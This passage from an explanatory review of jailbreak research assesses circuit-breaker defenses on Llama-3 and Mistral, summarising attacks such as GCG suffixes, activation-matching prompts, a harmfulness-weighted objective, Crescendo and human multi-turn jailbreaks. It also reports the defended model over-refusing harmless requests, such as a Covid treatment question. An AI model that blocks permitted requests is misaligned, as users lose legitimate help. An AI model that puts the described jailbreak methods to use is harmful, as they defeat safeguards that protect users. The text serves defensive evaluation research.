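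Zou and colleagues kept their figures of 15.7% and 9.6% in the NeurIPS 2024 proceedings version of their paper. They do not mention the critique in the text or appendices, and their reference list includes *Soft Prompt Threats* but not Schwinn and Geisler's report. The two groups had been in contact, since Schwinn and Geisler thank Zou and colleagues for releasing their code and models and for helping with the evaluation.

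The NeurIPS version also uses the disputed figures to compare RR with harmfulness probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal representations and stop the response when they detect harmful content. Under the embedding-space attack, the stronger of two probes had an ASR of 13.0% on Mistral, slightly better than RR's 15.7%, and 12.2% on Llama-3, slightly worse than RR's 9.6%. Zou and colleagues caution that the attacker did not know about the probes or try to evade them. Because the gaps are less than three points and the attack was too weak, these results give little indication of which defense would do better against a stronger attack.

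## What text-only attacks found

Someone who uses a model through a website can type anything but can't set its embeddings, so the 100% result doesn't show how well circuit breakers hold up against ordinary text. Schwinn and Geisler did not test this in the August 2024 version of their report, though they mention that other evaluators had found manual jailbreaks and say that a later update will include adaptive text attacks. Geisler published such an attack in February 2025, in a separate paper with other co-authors.

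In the original test by Zou and colleagues, the text-only attack PAIR had some success against both RR models. Later studies, most of them on Llama-3, reported attack success rates from almost zero to 100%. Much of this variation comes from how far the attackers adapted their methods to the defense.

### Suffixes and target responses

Circuit breakers did best against an attack prepared for a different model. In *AmpleGCG-Plus*, Kumar, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write suffixes, strings of apparently meaningless tokens that follow a harmful request. The training data included suffixes that GCG had found against Llama-2-7B-chat. With 200 suffixes per request, the attack broke that model on 95 of 100 test requests. When the researchers added circuit breakers to Llama-2-7B-chat with the original training code, the attack failed on all 100. On AdvBench, a larger set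 that included requests from the suffix writer's training data, it succeeded on 10 of 520.

A success rate of 1.9% after 200 attempts per request is a strong result for the defense, but the suffix writer was trained only against the undefended model. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the few successful suffixes produced internal representations that the defense's training had not covered.

Other researchers changed the agreeable phrase that GCG aims for. A few days after Gray Swan released its code and models, Thompson and Sklar (2024) of Confirm Labs asked in *Breaking Circuit Breakers* whether the defense was specialized to such phrases. They had the attack aim instead for responses that went straight to the content of an answer, and one of these targets broke the Llama-3 RR model. They called the vulnerability moderate. They also wrote that every attack in the original paper depended on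 a target response, but this is an overstatement because translated requests and human-written jailbreaks have none.

In an online discussion of the post, a critic objected that the authors had chosen the target response using a single request and then tested it on that same request. The critic added that a person or a second model has to write a plausible opening for each request, and that developers could easily train against such openings. The critic would still count it as a very strong result for circuit breakers if attackers succeeded by running GCG four times as often.

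One of the post's authors replied that the successful target was only the fourth they had tried. They argued that there are many possible openings and that they had seen no model come close to resisting them all. They had found the same weakness in other well-defended models, and they thought circuit breakers generalized better than most defenses. Another participant argued that a single failure is informative because robustness concerns the worst case. A failure on one request does prove that a gap exists, but not how common such gaps are.

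*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) reports results for GCG with its usual objective against Llama-3 with circuit breakers. The attack success rate was 2% in the main test, which used standard target responses, and 14% in an experiment that used targets chosen to suit the attacked model.

Thompson and Sklar also tried an attack that doesn't depend on a particular opening, which they describe in *FLRT* (2024). The attacker first makes a more toxic copy of a model, then searches for a prompt that brings the original model's internal activations close to those of the copy. Representation Rerouting alters these same activations. The search requires the model's weights, but anyone could type the resulting prompt. Thompson and Sklar reported that the attack broke the RR model easily, even when the prompt also had to read as fluent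 text.

Geisler and colleagues went further and replaced the objective itself. Instead of the probability of the agreeable opening, their attack maximizes

expected harmfulness = sum over all responses y of p( y | prompt ) × harmfulness( y )

A judge model scores the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 1. If its scores are accurate probabilities, the sum equals the probability of a harmful answer, so any improvement in the objective makes the attack stronger. The usual objective lacks this property, which is called consistency.

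The attack cannot sum over all possible responses, so it uses up to four at each step: a prepared example, a random response, the model's most likely response and, once the search has found one, an earlier harmful response. It then changes the prompt to make responses of above-average harmfulness more likely and the others less likely. The target therefore shifts toward harmful text that this particular model is likely to produce.

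On 200 HarmBench requests, the new objective raised GCG's attack success rate from 35% to 73% on the original Llama-3 and from 2% to 23% on the version with circuit breakers, which still resisted most of the attacks. Both versions of the attack used 20-token suffixes and ran for 500 steps. The researchers scored one response per request, so repeated sampling did not inflate the figures.

The abstract gives a larger increase, from 2% to 50%, but the two percentages describe different sets of requests. For the 50%, the researchers supplied harmful responses they had obtained from the original Llama-3 and counted only requests on which the attack on that model had worked. Those requests are probably easier. HarmBench's judge also guided the attack as well as scoring it, which could favor prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. The researchers saw no systematic problem in randomly chosen examples,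 though they noted that the defended model often began to stutter late in its answers.

### Conversations over several turns

These attacks all put the whole request into one message, but real users hold conversations. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, had experienced testers attack four defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct through a chat interface, using 240 HarmBench requests. Up to three testers worked independently on each request, for at most 30 minutes each. A jailbreak counted as a success only if a human reviewer and then GPT-4o approved it. GPT-4o rejected about 12% of the jailbreaks that reviewers had approved on the RR model.

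The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to one message, and counted a request as broken if any of them succeeded. The table compares the two attack success rates (ASRs) in percent. LAT trains a model to resist disturbances to its internal states, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through an answer.

| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
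| RR | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 (from the original paper) | 70.4 |

RR had the lowest human ASR of the four, but testers still got past it on more than half of the requests. Successful attacks took 13.9 minutes on average. Cygnet, which had done at least as well as RR in every text-only test in the original paper, did worse than RR against human testers. The ASR of automated attacks was therefore a poor predictor of which model would better resist human attackers.

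Li and colleagues warn against using the table to compare human testers directly with automated attacks. Testers could send as many messages as the time allowed and choose how randomly the model picked its words. They also cost far more than the automated attacks, and their skill varied. The study has no human ASR for Llama-3 without an added defense, so it can't show how much protection circuit breakers provided. But the verdicts are unusually well checked, so 51.7% is one of the more reliable figures for an RR model.

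Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) compared the Llama-3 RR model with the undefended original in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*. They automated Crescendo, an attack that starts with harmless-looking questions and builds on the model's own answers, and ran it 20 times for each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded in 54.2% of runs against the RR model, only slightly less often than against the original. A language model judged these runs, and its verdicts did not always match the researchers' criteria, so they carried out five successful attacks by hand for closer study.

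To find out why the circuit breakers had not engaged, the researchers used the texts from the defense's own training to train a small classifier. It distinguished harmful from harmless representations at layer 20, one of the layers where the rerouting loss applies, with 99.9% accuracy on examples it had not seen. They applied it to the harmful final answers from the five conversations. The more of the earlier conversation was in the model's context, the fewer of the answer's tokens the classifier labeled harmful. When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct harmful request, the representations of the same answer moved toward the harmful group.

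The result may reflect the weak point in the defense's design. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the representations behind the harmful text depended on the earlier conversation and that the training had not covered representations of that kind. Their sample was small, at five conversations. The model's representations were nearly identical when they put the whole conversation into a single message, so the gradual context seems to matter more than the alternation of speakers.

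### Refusals of harmless requests

A model can also lower its ASR by refusing more often in general. A model that refused every request would have an ASR of zero but be useless, so a fair test of a defense must also count refusals of harmless requests.

Thompson and Sklar found that the refusal rate on OR-Bench, which contains harmless requests that look harmful, rose from 4% for the original Llama-3 to 38.5% for the RR model. Zou and colleagues had reported a much smaller rise, from 2.2% to 6.2%, on WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots. One of the Confirm Labs researchers repeated the WildChat test on 200 conversations and got 5.5% and 9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

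Most WildChat requests have nothing to do with danger, and many of the refusals there concern copyright or are really requests for clarification. OR-Bench consists entirely of borderline requests, which are rare in everyday use but reveal shifts in where a model draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable requests. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 20% of the same WildChat requests but only 9% of those from OR-Bench, while the RR model refused a larger share of the OR-Bench requests. The RR model's training data may have widened the gap between its two refusal rates, since the retain set included ordinary instructional conversations, which resemble WildChat more than OR-Bench.

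The Confirm Labs researcher argued that the RR model had begun to react to alarming words instead of the whole request. For example, it refused to help someone with Covid who asked for treatment "without breaking the law". The researcher said that making a model refuse more readily is the easiest way to catch more harmful requests, so the improvement in robustness looked less impressive given that the model also refused harmless ones. Another participant thought it was acceptable for a model to refuse requests worded so suspiciously.

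The researcher outside both groups who had rerun the embedding-space attack disagreed that the model was reacting only to alarming words. The Llama-3 RR model also refused veiled threats that contained no such words, and harmful requests in French. After a day of experiments, the researcher judged that the model generalized well to new kinds of harmful requests. Its most common response by far was to refuse outright, although Zou and colleagues had presented it as interrupting itself partway through a harmful answer. The researcher had earlier bet that simple harmfulness probes would match circuit breakers, but conceded after testing them that they did not.

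Some of the testers who worked for Li and colleagues said that particular terms interrupted the conversation with gibberish, and that the conversation could not recover afterward. One said this could happen even with a general question about what doctors do, once the answer mentioned disease. These impressions come from an optional survey, but they agree with the OR-Bench figures.

Sensitivity to explicit signs of harm would also explain much of the pattern in the attack results. GCG and *AmpleGCG-Plus* add a suffix to an openly harmful request, and the defense stopped most of these attacks. Crescendo hides the signs of harm for as long as possible, and the defense made little difference against it. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, which would require comparing models that refuse harmless requests equally often.

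### What an adaptive evaluation requires

A co-author of the circuit-breaker paper defended it in an online discussion in June 2024, before Schwinn and Geisler's report came out. The co-author wrote that the team had never claimed that no jailbreaks remained, that they had found one by hand after about a week, and that people known for jailbreaking had found the model very hard to break. The co-author added that a model that withstood the community for more than a day would be a tremendous advance. The model was probably Cygnet, since the RR models came out later. Another commenter later reported that someone had jailbroken Cygnet in three hours.

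This is a reasonable defense against the charge that circuit breakers are imperfect, but Zou and colleagues claimed more than added difficulty. They wrote that their method removes a model's "ability to produce harmful outputs", and a model that gives harmful answers after 15 minutes of conversation still has that ability.

The highest text-only figure, an ASR of 100% on HarmBench, comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, attacked twelve published defenses. They attacked circuit breakers with reinforcement learning, using the score for each prompt to train a language model to propose better ones. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none exploited the scoring, which answers the main doubt about the embedding-space result. But they discuss circuit breakers in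 only a few lines, without naming the attacked model or giving the number of attempts per request.

Nasr and colleagues' explanation of the failure fits circuit breakers less well. They group the method with defenses that train on known attacks and then fail against new ones, but Representation Rerouting trains on harmful text rather than attacks. It did generalize to many unseen attacks. Its limitation was that it did not generalize to harmful text in unfamiliar contexts.

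The paper also sets out what a convincing test requires. The attacker must know how the defense works and change strategy to counter it, and the evaluator should not set an artificially low limit on the attacker's computation. People should also try to break the defense, because they still find openings that automated searches miss. In a subset of the paper's other tests, an automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and human attackers, taken together, in all of them. Finally, someone has to check the judge's verdicts. Nasr and colleagues add that no such test can prove that a defense is robust, only that evaluators tried as hard as possible to break it and failed.

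A fixed set of attacks can't meet this standard, for a reason that follows from the definition of vulnerability. A request is vulnerable if at least one permitted input draws out a harmful answer. Therefore, if the judge makes no mistakes,

share of requests broken by the tested attacks ≤ share of requests that are vulnerable

Each additional attack can raise the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeds, but never lower it. The 8.3% that six automated attacks achieved together on the Llama-3 RR model was therefore a correct lower bound, and the testers' 51.7% on the same requests was a better one. The 3.8% average in the original paper is less informative than either, because an attacker uses the method that works rather than choosing one at random.

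Using familiar attacks during development makes the problem worse. Zou and colleagues chose their training settings based on how the models did against ready-made attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. This is normal practice, and they kept the final test requests separate. But it favors settings that work against known kinds of attack, and those settings may not work against someone who has studied the defense.

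Nasr and colleagues allowed unlimited resources in their adaptive test and say that they did not set out to study how hard each defense is to break. Their 100% result therefore does not refute the claim that circuit breakers make attacks harder. Testing that claim would require measuring the time or computation that adaptive attackers need with and without the defense. The testers' 13.9 minutes is a start, but nobody timed the same people on the original Llama-3.
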